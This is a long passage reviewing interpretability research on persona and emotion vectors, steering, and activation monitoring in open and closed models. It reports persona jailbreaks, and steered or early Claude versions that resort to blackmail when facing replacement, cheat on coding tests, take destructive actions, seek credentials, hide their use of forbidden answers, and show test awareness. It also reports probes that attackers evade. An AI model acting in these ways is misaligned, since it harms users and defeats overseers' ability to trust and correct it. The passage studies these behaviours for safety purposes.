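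The capping experiment is better evidence of that, because it changes the activations and leaves the prompt alone. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Each one asked the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without intervention, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the harmful requests alone. With the best settings, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and some settings slightly improved them.

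The reduction is relative, so a model that gave harmful answers to 80 out of 100 jailbreaks would still give them to about 32. The researchers also chose the settings by trying a range of them on the same kinds of test that they report, so a fresh set of jailbreaks might show a smaller effect. They published capping results only for Qwen and Llama, not for Gemma.

They also replayed a handful of long conversations in which drift had led to visibly harmful replies. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of machine mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user a pioneer. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen hedged and Llama identified the signs of serious distress. The replays kept the user's messages fixed, although a real user would have reacted to the different answers.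 Anthropic's summary of the research, *assistant axis*, points to a public demonstration on the website Neuronpedia, where anyone can chat with a standard and a capped model and watch each model's position on the axis.

### Fifty-three traits in two models

The Assistant Axis measures one broad quality, so a specific trait such as sycophancy or coldness needs its own vector. Most earlier studies had covered only a few traits each, but Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b: 17 concern how a therapist talks to patients, 19 are generic traits such as sarcasm and optimism, eight suit a primary-school teacher, and nine suit an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks for a user.

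They sorted the traits with two numbers. B is the judge's average score for the trait, from 0 to 100, when nobody steers the model. Δ is the average gain at the highest steering strength, taken over the layers they tried:

Δ = average over layers of (score at α = 2.5 − score at α = 0)

A trait counts as natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10, meaning the model already shows it and steering adds little. It counts as steerable if B is below 70, Δ is at least 10, and the score trends upwards with steering strength in at least one layer. It counts as intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the recipe yields no usable vector.

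| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The generic row for gpt-oss-20b totals 18 because it omits "evil", for which the model would not write positive examples. Zeng and colleagues later got a working "evil" direction from a modified version of the model, but the original, when steered, still sometimes refused partway through its written reasoning.

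Both models showed the helpful traits without steering and the unhelpful ones mostly with it. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the therapist traits as desirable. These included all six natural traits, such as empathy and trustworthiness. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural in either model. Steering increased hyperbole the most in both models. Impoliteness and hallucination were also among the largest increases in Qwen, as was sycophancy in gpt-oss.

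Zeng and colleagues conclude that models default to the norms of their training and that steering brings out departures from those norms. Their evidence fits this conclusion, but part of the pattern follows from the scoring scale. A trait that starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, so it counts as natural however well its vector works. Testing whether such a trait has a working direction requires steering against it to see whether the score falls, which Zeng and colleagues did not do systematically.

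The label "intractable" can also be misleading. If steering raises a trait by 40 points at one layer and does nothing at the other four, Δ is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, and the trait counts as intractable even though one layer controls it well. Zeng and colleagues tested different cut-offs. Moving the one for B between 65 and 75 changed no labels, but moving the one for Δ between 5 and 15 changed up to ten per model, nearly a fifth of the traits. The broad pattern stayed the same, but the label for any one trait is not very reliable.

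The contrast between the models in the generic row is harder to interpret. Qwen looks pliable, while gpt-oss has more traits that it either already shows or resists. The models come from different companies and differ in size, architecture and training, so two cases aren't enough to tell which of these matters. gpt-oss-20b also judged both models, so it graded its own answers. When it and GPT-4.1-mini both judged a third model on three traits, their scores followed much the same pattern.

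Steering with two traits at once worked less reliably. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of generic traits in Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs, both traits came through clearly. In 67, one trait dominated, and in 40, both fell more than 20 points below the scores they had reached alone. All 40 of these pairs combined traits that were steerable on their own. The researchers applied both vectors at full strength, so lower strengths might combine better.

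### The cost of covering many traits

Each trait takes roughly ten hours of processor time, so a full set of 53 takes more than 500 hours for one model, or about three weeks on a single processor. Most of that time is spent finding a layer and a strength, and neither carries over reliably from one model to the next. The best layer was most often the 20th in Qwen3-8B and the 15th in gpt-oss-20b. *Steering at the Source* offers a possible explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona direction in the stream changes gradually through the early layers, then abruptly after the attention part of layer 20 adds its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the abrupt change comes at layer 14. If a persona takes shape at a particular point in each model, researchers have to find that point in each new model.

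Zeng and colleagues propose a shortcut that skips the sweep. They score the model's unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions and classify a trait as natural if the average is at least 70. Otherwise they classify it as steerable, unless the model refuses to write positive examples. The results matched the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the unsteered score is already half of the full procedure's rule. The shortcut needs only text, so it could show which traits a closed model displays by default, but not whether the other traits have usable directions.

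Researchers can also reuse vectors they already have. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered Gemma and Qwen models with vectors for critical roles such as "sceptic" and "judge", and compared them with a vector made to control sycophancy. Selected role vectors had 68 per cent of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen. The steering strength still had to be tuned for the task, so reusing a vector avoids the extraction but only part of the search for the right settings. The study checked for factual errors on just 16 facts and did not test whether steering harmed the models' general abilities.

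### Does the direction itself matter?

Zeng and colleagues had no random vectors to compare theirs with. Jalal-Kamali did include a random direction, in experiments on Llama 3.3 70B.

Jalal-Kamali studied Llama's habit of asking the user a clarifying question instead of answering. Llama did this on 42 of 100 requests with a mildly uncomfortable premise, such as an unkind message. Jalal-Kamali recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict whether it would ask a question. On prompts held back from training, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5.

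Some of that accuracy came from the prompts. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 with activations from Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the answers. Ambiguous requests are more likely to lead to questions, and even a small model's activations contain information about ambiguity. Only the gap between 0.72 and 0.87 can be specific to the larger model, and part of that gap may exist because the larger model represents the prompt in finer detail.

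The steering results are stronger. Jalal-Kamali built a vector from half of the prompts by subtracting averages and applied it at layer 40 of 80 to the other half:

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that asked a question (per cent) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

Activations at that layer typically had a length of 12.1, so the strongest setting added a vector about as long as the activation. The answers were still fluent.

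Removing the direction at every layer reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the number of questions at 19 and 23. The two halves of the prompts also gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

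This is good evidence that a direction controls a habit in a 70-billion-weight model, but the habit is narrow and the test used only 100 prompts. The direction also didn't account for the whole habit, since the model still asked some questions without it.

The original answers came from a hosting company's optimised version of Llama, but Jalal-Kamali steered a copy run from the published weights. Without steering, 48 of the copy's 50 answers received the same label as the hosted ones. For this behaviour, at least, a researcher could draw conclusions about the hosted service by studying the downloaded weights.

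### When persona vectors form

An open-weight release usually contains only the finished model. But the developers of OLMo-3-7B also published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used 17 of these checkpoints to find out when vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour first appear.

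A model at that stage hasn't learned to follow a system prompt, so the researchers instead described a character called Alex who had the trait, and recast each question as a situation that Alex faced. They could extract working vectors after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Vectors may form even earlier, but before that point the model wrote too poorly for the method to work. The evil trait was near its full effect very early, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

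The early vectors also worked on the finished assistant, even though the directions had shifted considerably by then. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is still far from chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine similarity close to 0.

Most of the drop in how far the evil and sycophancy vectors could move the model came from a later stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The vectors still had some effect after it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* interprets this as evidence that assistant training adjusts characters the model already has. Lu and colleagues report a compatible result. When they steered pretrained models with no assistant training towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, the models more often described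 themselves as helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants.

The effects were modest. In one comparison on OLMo, steering raised the average evil score by about 11 points, from 1.5 out of 100. The findings mostly held for Apertus-8B, whose training data and code are published, but that model's early evil vectors had almost no effect on its finished assistant. A vector from an earlier version of a model is therefore worth trying, but it needs to be tested on the model itself.

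### Closed weights and limited hardware

The tested models are very different from the ones most people use. Lu and colleagues could use only open-weight models because their pipeline "requires access to model internals", and they chose the largest ones their computing resources allowed. They add that "none of these are frontier models". All three of their models are dense and lack reasoning training, apart from Qwen's optional thinking mode, which they switched off. They recommend repeating the work on frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models.

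The models in these studies are much older than they would need to be if closed weights were the only constraint. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, 20 months before Jalal-Kamali's study appeared. The time needed to carry out and write up research explains some of the delay, but not why researchers choose the smaller models in a family. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b together with gpt-oss-20b, and Zeng and colleagues used the smaller one. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* gives "relatively small size" as the reason for choosing both of its models.

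Memory is one obstacle even for a model with 20 billion weights. Zeng and colleagues had to limit the length of gpt-oss-20b's answers to fit the experiment in the memory of an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, would need nine 80-gigabyte processors even at 8 bits per weight.

Jalal-Kamali compared the behaviour of six models, only one of which was left as a candidate for internal study. Closed weights ruled out looking inside four of them (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max). DeepSeek-R1 has open weights, but Jalal-Kamali tested it only from the outside, and describes Llama as the one open-weight model in the study whose published weights matched the hosted version.

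Persona-vector studies of the largest open-weight models, such as the full-size DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models or gpt-oss-120b, appear to be rare. This gap matters because many leading open-weight models are mixtures of experts, and steering may work differently in them. They still have a residual stream, so the method needs no change, but steering changes the activation that the router uses to choose experts. Suppose a router scores expert A by the first number in the activation and expert B by the second, and picks the higher score. It sends a token with activation (2, −1) to A. Steering by 4 along (0, 1) changes the activation to (2, 3), and the token goes to B. The switch happens at a strength of 3, so a small increase near that point can send the token to a different expert. Steering can work in gpt-oss-20b, a small mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3.6 billion of its weights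 for each token, but that result doesn't show how steering behaves in a model many times larger.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* tracked several persona vectors through the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before the answer, and their activations can move between personas along the way. An average over the whole response would hide these changes. Anyone monitoring a reasoning model would need to decide whether to measure the reasoning, the answer or both.

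With more hardware, outsiders could test these larger designs and so study models within a few months of the frontier in capability. They still couldn't infer the character of a particular closed model from the results, since two equally capable models can have quite different personalities. There are hints that open and closed models share some internal structure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* tried to repeat earlier work that had found 171 emotion directions in Claude. In both of its small models, the main axis of variation among emotions tracked how pleasant they are, with correlations as high as 0.76 and 0.83. This similarity doesn't show that open and closed models are equally sycophantic, and researchers would have to measure sycophancy in the closed model itself.

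## Do the methods work on closed models when the developer runs them?

The developer of a closed model has access to its weights, which outsiders lack. It runs the model on machines it controls, so it can record and change any activation, just as a university group can with a downloaded copy of Llama.

The developer can't just reuse a vector from an open-weight model, though. A persona vector from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so nobody can add it to a stream of a different width. Even if the widths matched, the vector wouldn't carry over, because each model develops its own arrangement of directions during training. Suppose politeness lies along (0, 1) in one model, while in another it lies along (1, 0) and (0, 1) tracks the length of the answer. Adding the first model's politeness vector to the second model would make its answers longer but no more polite. Vectors sometimes carry over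 between versions of the same model, as they did between OLMo's checkpoints. Otherwise the developer has to repeat the procedure, collecting new answers and subtracting new averages.

Developers have published work of this kind from research, pre-release audits, and monitoring of live traffic. Most of the published evidence about character comes from research and audits.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

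Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's closed models. The team works at Anthropic and includes Runjin Chen, who led the original work on persona vectors, and the recipe is similar. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, which comes to 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens, starting at the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m is the average for one emotion and m̄ the average across all the emotions, the vector is

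v = m − m̄

The "desperate" vector therefore points from the average emotion towards desperation, whereas a persona vector usually points away from the trait's opposite.

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and removed these directions from the vectors.

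In one check, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied between prompts. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading on "afraid" went up and the reading on "calm" went down. In another check, the model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Readings on the "blissful" vector correlated with these scores at 0.71, and readings on "hostile" at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

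Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters at each point in the text, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. So they don't directly measure a lasting trait. A high reading on "angry" might come from a furious email the model is summarising. Still, the steering experiments showed that changing these short-lived readings can change how the model tends to behave.

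In one experiment, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the assistant with another AI system. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios without steering. The released model rarely does this.

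A second experiment tested for reward hacking, which is passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. The model had to write programs to pass sets of tests that could be passed only by cheating. The table gives the percentage of runs with the bad behaviour. Strengths are fractions of the average length of the stream at that layer.

| Behaviour | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
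|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (strength 0.05) | 72 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Reward hacking, seven tasks (strongest settings) | about 70 | about 5 | about 10 | about 65 |
| Reward hacking, one of the seven (strength 0.05) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

These are large effects for such small changes to the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the rise from 5 to 70 per cent as fourteen-fold, but that compares steering away from desperation with steering towards it. On the single task in the last row, the unsteered model cheated 30 per cent of the time, and steering raised that a little over threefold.

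An emotion's effect on blackmail depended on more than whether it was pleasant. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Anger made it more common at moderate strength but less common at high strength, when the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage.

### Cheating in a calm tone

The single task in the table was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function. Steered towards desperation, the model noticed that the numbers in each test list rose in equal steps. It wrote a program that checked the first ten entries for this pattern and then applied a formula for such lists. The program passed the tests but would return a wrong total, without warning, for a list that broke the pattern after the tenth entry.

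Anyone who read the code closely could have found the trick, but the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical and showed no desperation. Steering away from "calm" led to the same kind of cheating, but with obvious signs of agitation, including "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and an explicit question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

This finding is the study's best argument for reading activations as well as text, because a judge who scored the transcript for emotional tone would have missed the cause. But the evidence is an example transcript, and Anthropic claims only that this happened "in some cases". The researchers also induced the desperation themselves by steering the model. The experiment shows that the vector can change behaviour without changing tone, but not how often an unsteered model writes calmly while its "desperate" vector is highly active.

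### Sycophancy, harshness and the effects of training

Sycophancy is the study's clearest example of a trait. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model attributed this to coincidence and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. It called the ability a profound gift when the "loving" vector was added, and told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist when the "calm" vector was subtracted. A developer who tried to reduce flattery by suppressing warmth might therefore make the assistant needlessly blunt.

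Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the finished model with the version from before assistant training. The training raised the readings on "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered those on "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The shifts were similar for neutral and distressing prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, so the training seems to have made the assistant more subdued in general. The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions, which the researchers consider likely but did not set out to test.

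### Persona vectors in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, came out five days after the emotion study. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking, so most outsiders couldn't even ask it test questions.

The audit used emotion vectors, persona vectors, steering, sparse autoencoder features and a newer tool, the activation verbaliser, which describes an activation in words. Anthropic had tried similar tools when it assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the Mythos analyses on several early versions of the model and warns that the final version may behave differently.

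Anthropic used persona vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete. It took real sessions from Claude Code, its programming tool, in which an early version of the model had acted destructively. It cut each transcript just before the action and had the model continue from there many times with different vectors added. Adding persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and do less damage. Even without steering, readings on these vectors were lower before the model took a destructive action than before it paused to think.

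This is good evidence that persona vectors work in a closed frontier model, because the readings and the steering agree and the test cases came from real work. It doesn't show that the final model is cautious, because Anthropic chose an early version in which the problem was more pronounced.

Using the emotion vectors to steer towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "calm" had reduced both blackmail and reward hacking, so a developer can't assume that making a model calmer will make it safer. Anthropic suggests that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones make it stop and think.

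Stronger steering can also reverse an effect. One sparse autoencoder feature represented unsafe and risky code, and it was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When the feature was amplified, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused, rather than search harder. Suppressing the feature also ended the search, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means without considering the risky option. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the act and its wrongness, and that at high strength the wrongness has more influence on what the model does. Anyone who tested only one strength could easily misread what such a direction does.

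Anthropic also used steering to check its own tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make its character look better than it is. The auditors steered an early version of the model away from directions associated with being tested or watched. It became moderately more willing to help with misuse, but its tendencies towards power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Steering with vectors built from unrelated sentences, such as sentences about trains, had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance. Even when steered away from the test-related directions, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

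### Watching a model during training

During training, Anthropic regularly sampled Mythos Preview's transcripts and measured how strongly each activated features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model had merely read or written fiction about the concept. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

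In one flagged case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it emptied them. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such a workaround might teach the model to ignore restrictions in general. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the features revealed, but never used the features' values as a direct training signal. It doesn't explain why, though a likely reason is that a model trained not to trigger a detector may learn to evade it.

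In another case, Anthropic had told the model not to look at certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and used it without saying so. It also widened the margin of error it reported, writing in its reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The text alone exposed the deception. The activations showed that no worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it came across the answer by accident.

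The tools were less useful for explaining how training had changed the model's behaviour. The same feature could have different effects at different stages, and Anthropic sometimes learned more by searching the training data for commands that matched the bad behaviour.

### Natural language autoencoders

The activation verbaliser is meant for cases where nobody knows what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic trains it.

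The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to compute the original activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to make the squared distance between them,

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. A description that leaves out important information gives the reconstructor little to work with, so the verbaliser learns to include it. To get started, both models first train on summaries of ordinary text by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, some early versions produced gibberish that the reconstructor could nevertheless decode.

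The researchers score the reconstruction by how much it improves on always guessing the average activation. If the activation is h = (0, 1), the average is (0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.8), then the guess has a squared error of 1 and the reconstruction has one of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, averaged over many activations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also become more informative as reconstruction improves.

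Nothing in the training rewards truth, and the descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they described general themes or recurred across several tokens. These tests covered only claims about the input text, which are much easier to check than claims about what the model believes or intends.

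Steering is one way to test the verbaliser's descriptions. In an experiment on Opus 4.6, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbaliser's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. In this case, at least, the descriptions captured something that affected the answer.

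In the audit of Mythos Preview, the method also found some awareness of being tested in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in simulated scenarios, and in most of these the model's output didn't mention it. The figure for real coding sessions was about 0.3 per cent, so it is unlikely that the verbaliser reports test awareness regardless of context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless consider such figures suitable only for comparing one test with another, because they depend on how many tokens are sampled.

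The experiment closest to a test of character used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its trainers had taught it to exploit known errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to work out what was wrong with the model. Agents that could talk to the model and read the verbaliser's descriptions could identify the motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

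The descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model included the motive, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through covered only individual habits. An auditor who reads a single layer could therefore miss a motive that is visible in another. The descriptions did not help the agents find significantly more habits, and were most useful for connecting a habit to the reason behind it.

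Training one of these autoencoders requires the model's weights, because both halves start as copies of the model. Anthropic has released its training code and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models, and Neuronpedia (2026) lets anyone try them in a browser. Outsiders can therefore test the method on those models, but they can't check the readings from Claude.

### Live monitoring in Gemini

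Google DeepMind now runs activation probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed these probes. The probes use activations from a middle layer to estimate whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack.

The probe detects a property of the user's request, not a trait of Gemini. It runs only on the prompt, so it would give much the same reading whether the model was about to refuse or comply. Kramár and colleagues mention probes on the model's output as future work.

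The engineering results would still matter for monitoring a trait in live use. Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, partly because averaging dilutes a brief signal. If ten tokens score 5 and 9,990 score 0, the average is 0.005 and the maximum is 5. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens worked better. A persona-vector monitor that averages over an answer could fail in the same way if the model flattered the user in one sentence of a long report. The probes also take little enough compute to run on all traffic, with a language model checking the uncertain cases, but they did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to avoid detection.

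So a developer can read a closed model's activations while the public is using it. Anthropic's work on reading the model's character covers experiments, training and release audits, but not deployment. The summary of the emotion study describes monitoring for desperation in deployment as a potential application.

### Can anyone else check the results?

Anthropic trained the models it studied, built the tools, chose the layers and selected the transcripts to publish. Claude models wrote the emotion stories, sorted the flagged transcripts and graded many of the results. Outsiders can't rerun any of this on Claude, so they can't check whether another layer, another judge or a random selection of transcripts would have led to different conclusions.

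Many of Anthropic's findings are unflattering, including a model that hides evidence of what it has done, which makes it less likely that the company was simply advertising. The methods are also public, and others have applied them to small open-weight models with similar results. These replications support the methods, but they can't confirm that a particular version of Claude blackmails 72 per cent of the time when steered, and they don't protect against a developer leaving out its worst results.

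Outsiders can still examine the reasoning. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), by a cosmologist at Cambridge, sets out two readings of the Mythos results. In the first, the emotion vectors correspond to internal states that work like emotions and drive behaviour. In the second, the model represents the situation it is in, such as having few options left or being watched, and the vectors pick this up only because people describe such situations in emotional language.

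If the second reading is right, a monitor built on emotion vectors could miss some of the most dangerous behaviour. For example, if every emotion vector lies along (1, 0) and the model represents concealment along (0, 1), an activation of (0, 5) would score zero on every emotion vector even though it strongly represents concealment.

Peiris points out that Anthropic applied different tools to different episodes, so the published results can't settle the question:

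| Type of episode | Emotion vectors reported | Sparse autoencoder features reported |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes |
| Covering up a violation | No | Yes |
| Cheating after repeated failure | Yes | No |

Peiris argues that the situational reading is simpler and explains more. It explains why "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, have the same effect on destructive actions, since both suit a situation that calls for care. It also explains why the model's readings on "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a faulty proof. On this view, the vectors were responding to the situation of handing in finished work.

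Some of the other arguments are weaker. People are often satisfied with wrong answers, so the faulty proof does little to undermine the emotional reading. Peiris also claims that the steered model should have sounded desperate if desperation drove the cheating, but a state can affect what someone does without affecting their tone. At one point the note reverses the finding, stating that steering towards desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, when Sofroniew and colleagues reported more cheating in an unchanged tone.

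Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during the cover-ups. If they stayed flat while the features for concealment were strongly active, emotion-based monitoring would have a serious blind spot. If they moved together with those features, Peiris would count that in favour of the emotional reading, but this result would be less decisive than the first because the situational reading also allows emotions and situations to overlap. Peiris accepts that working out what drives the behaviour would take further experiments in which researchers change the activations.

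Anthropic already has the transcripts, vectors and features, so the measurement should take little new work, but nobody outside the company can make it.

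## How can an outsider measure a closed model's character from its answers?

Anyone who can send text to a closed model can study its character through its behaviour. The tester asks it the same questions many times, scores the answers, and counts how often a trait appears. Such a test can show that a model flatters its users, and does so more than another model, but not what inside the model produces the flattery.

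### From questions to a score

The tester first writes a fixed set of questions and chooses the exact model version, the system prompt, any earlier conversation, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers, so the tester asks it repeatedly, usually in a new conversation each time.

A fixed rule or a judge then scores the answers. A fixed rule might count words or search for phrases typical of a refusal. It always gives the same answer the same score, but it detects only what its author thought to list. A judge can recognise flattery in many forms, but it also makes errors.

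The score also needs a baseline. Suppose a model praises a weak essay in 60 of 100 answers when the user claims to have written it. The model may be sycophantic, or it may just have low standards. If it praises the same essay in 35 of 100 answers when the user says a stranger wrote it, the difference of 25 percentage points is a better measure of sycophancy. The 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is about 13 points with 100 answers in each condition, but about 30 points with 20 in each, so the same difference in the smaller sample would be compatible with no sycophancy.

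Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. If none of 300 test conversations contains a threat, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would produce no threats in 300 conversations about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One clear example proves that a model can behave in a certain way, but finding none only puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to do so in conversations like those in the test.

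### Persona drift in long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues used activations to follow persona drift in open-weight models. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift using only the models' text, which let them include closed models. They collected 57 long working sessions with Claude Code or Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, from 29 volunteers. The sessions contain 12,210 user messages, and 48 of the 57 are software work.

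Asking a model about its feelings partway through a session could change the rest of the session. To avoid this, the researchers copied the conversation up to a chosen point, asked the question in the copy, and then threw the copy away. They could do this many times in one session without any question affecting the next. The copy is only text, so they could also send it to any model with an API.

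The 25 test questions cover five topics: who the model is, its experiences, its preferences, its relationship with the user, and its role as a programmer ("Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?"). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer, seeing only the question and the answer. It gave 3 to an answer in the usual assistant manner, such as one that disclaims personal preferences, and 0 to one that states a preference outright.

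Any long text might change a model's answers, whatever it says. So the researchers also asked each question after filler, meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real conversation. If F is the average score for a question after filler, R the average after the real session, and n the number of questions, the drift gap is

Δ = (1/n) Σ (F − R)

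Suppose the answers to three questions score 3, 3 and 2 after filler, and 1, 3 and 1 after the real session. The differences are 2, 0 and 1, so the average gap is Δ = 3 ÷ 3 = 1. A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from its usual assistant manner.

For the main comparison, Ding and colleagues took one Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns, copied it at 12 points, and tested 23 models from ten organisations. On the five programming questions, the gap was at least 0.30 on the scale from 0 to 3 for 17 of the 23 models. The gap was smaller for 22 of the models when all 25 questions were included. The largest gap, +1.00 for Kimi K2.6, comes from a single point in the session. The table gives average scores on the programming questions for six of the other models.

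| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the company behind a model nor reasoning training predicted the size of the gap. Models with similarly small gaps can also behave quite differently. Llama kept its assistant manner in both conditions, while Opus 4.1 already voiced preferences freely after filler and had little room to change further in the other condition.

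The shift was limited to certain kinds of question. On factual questions, such as the capital of France, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested. In six models that drifted, questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of only 0.09, compared with 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user. The models had become more likely to voice opinions, but their answers about what they were had mostly stayed the same.

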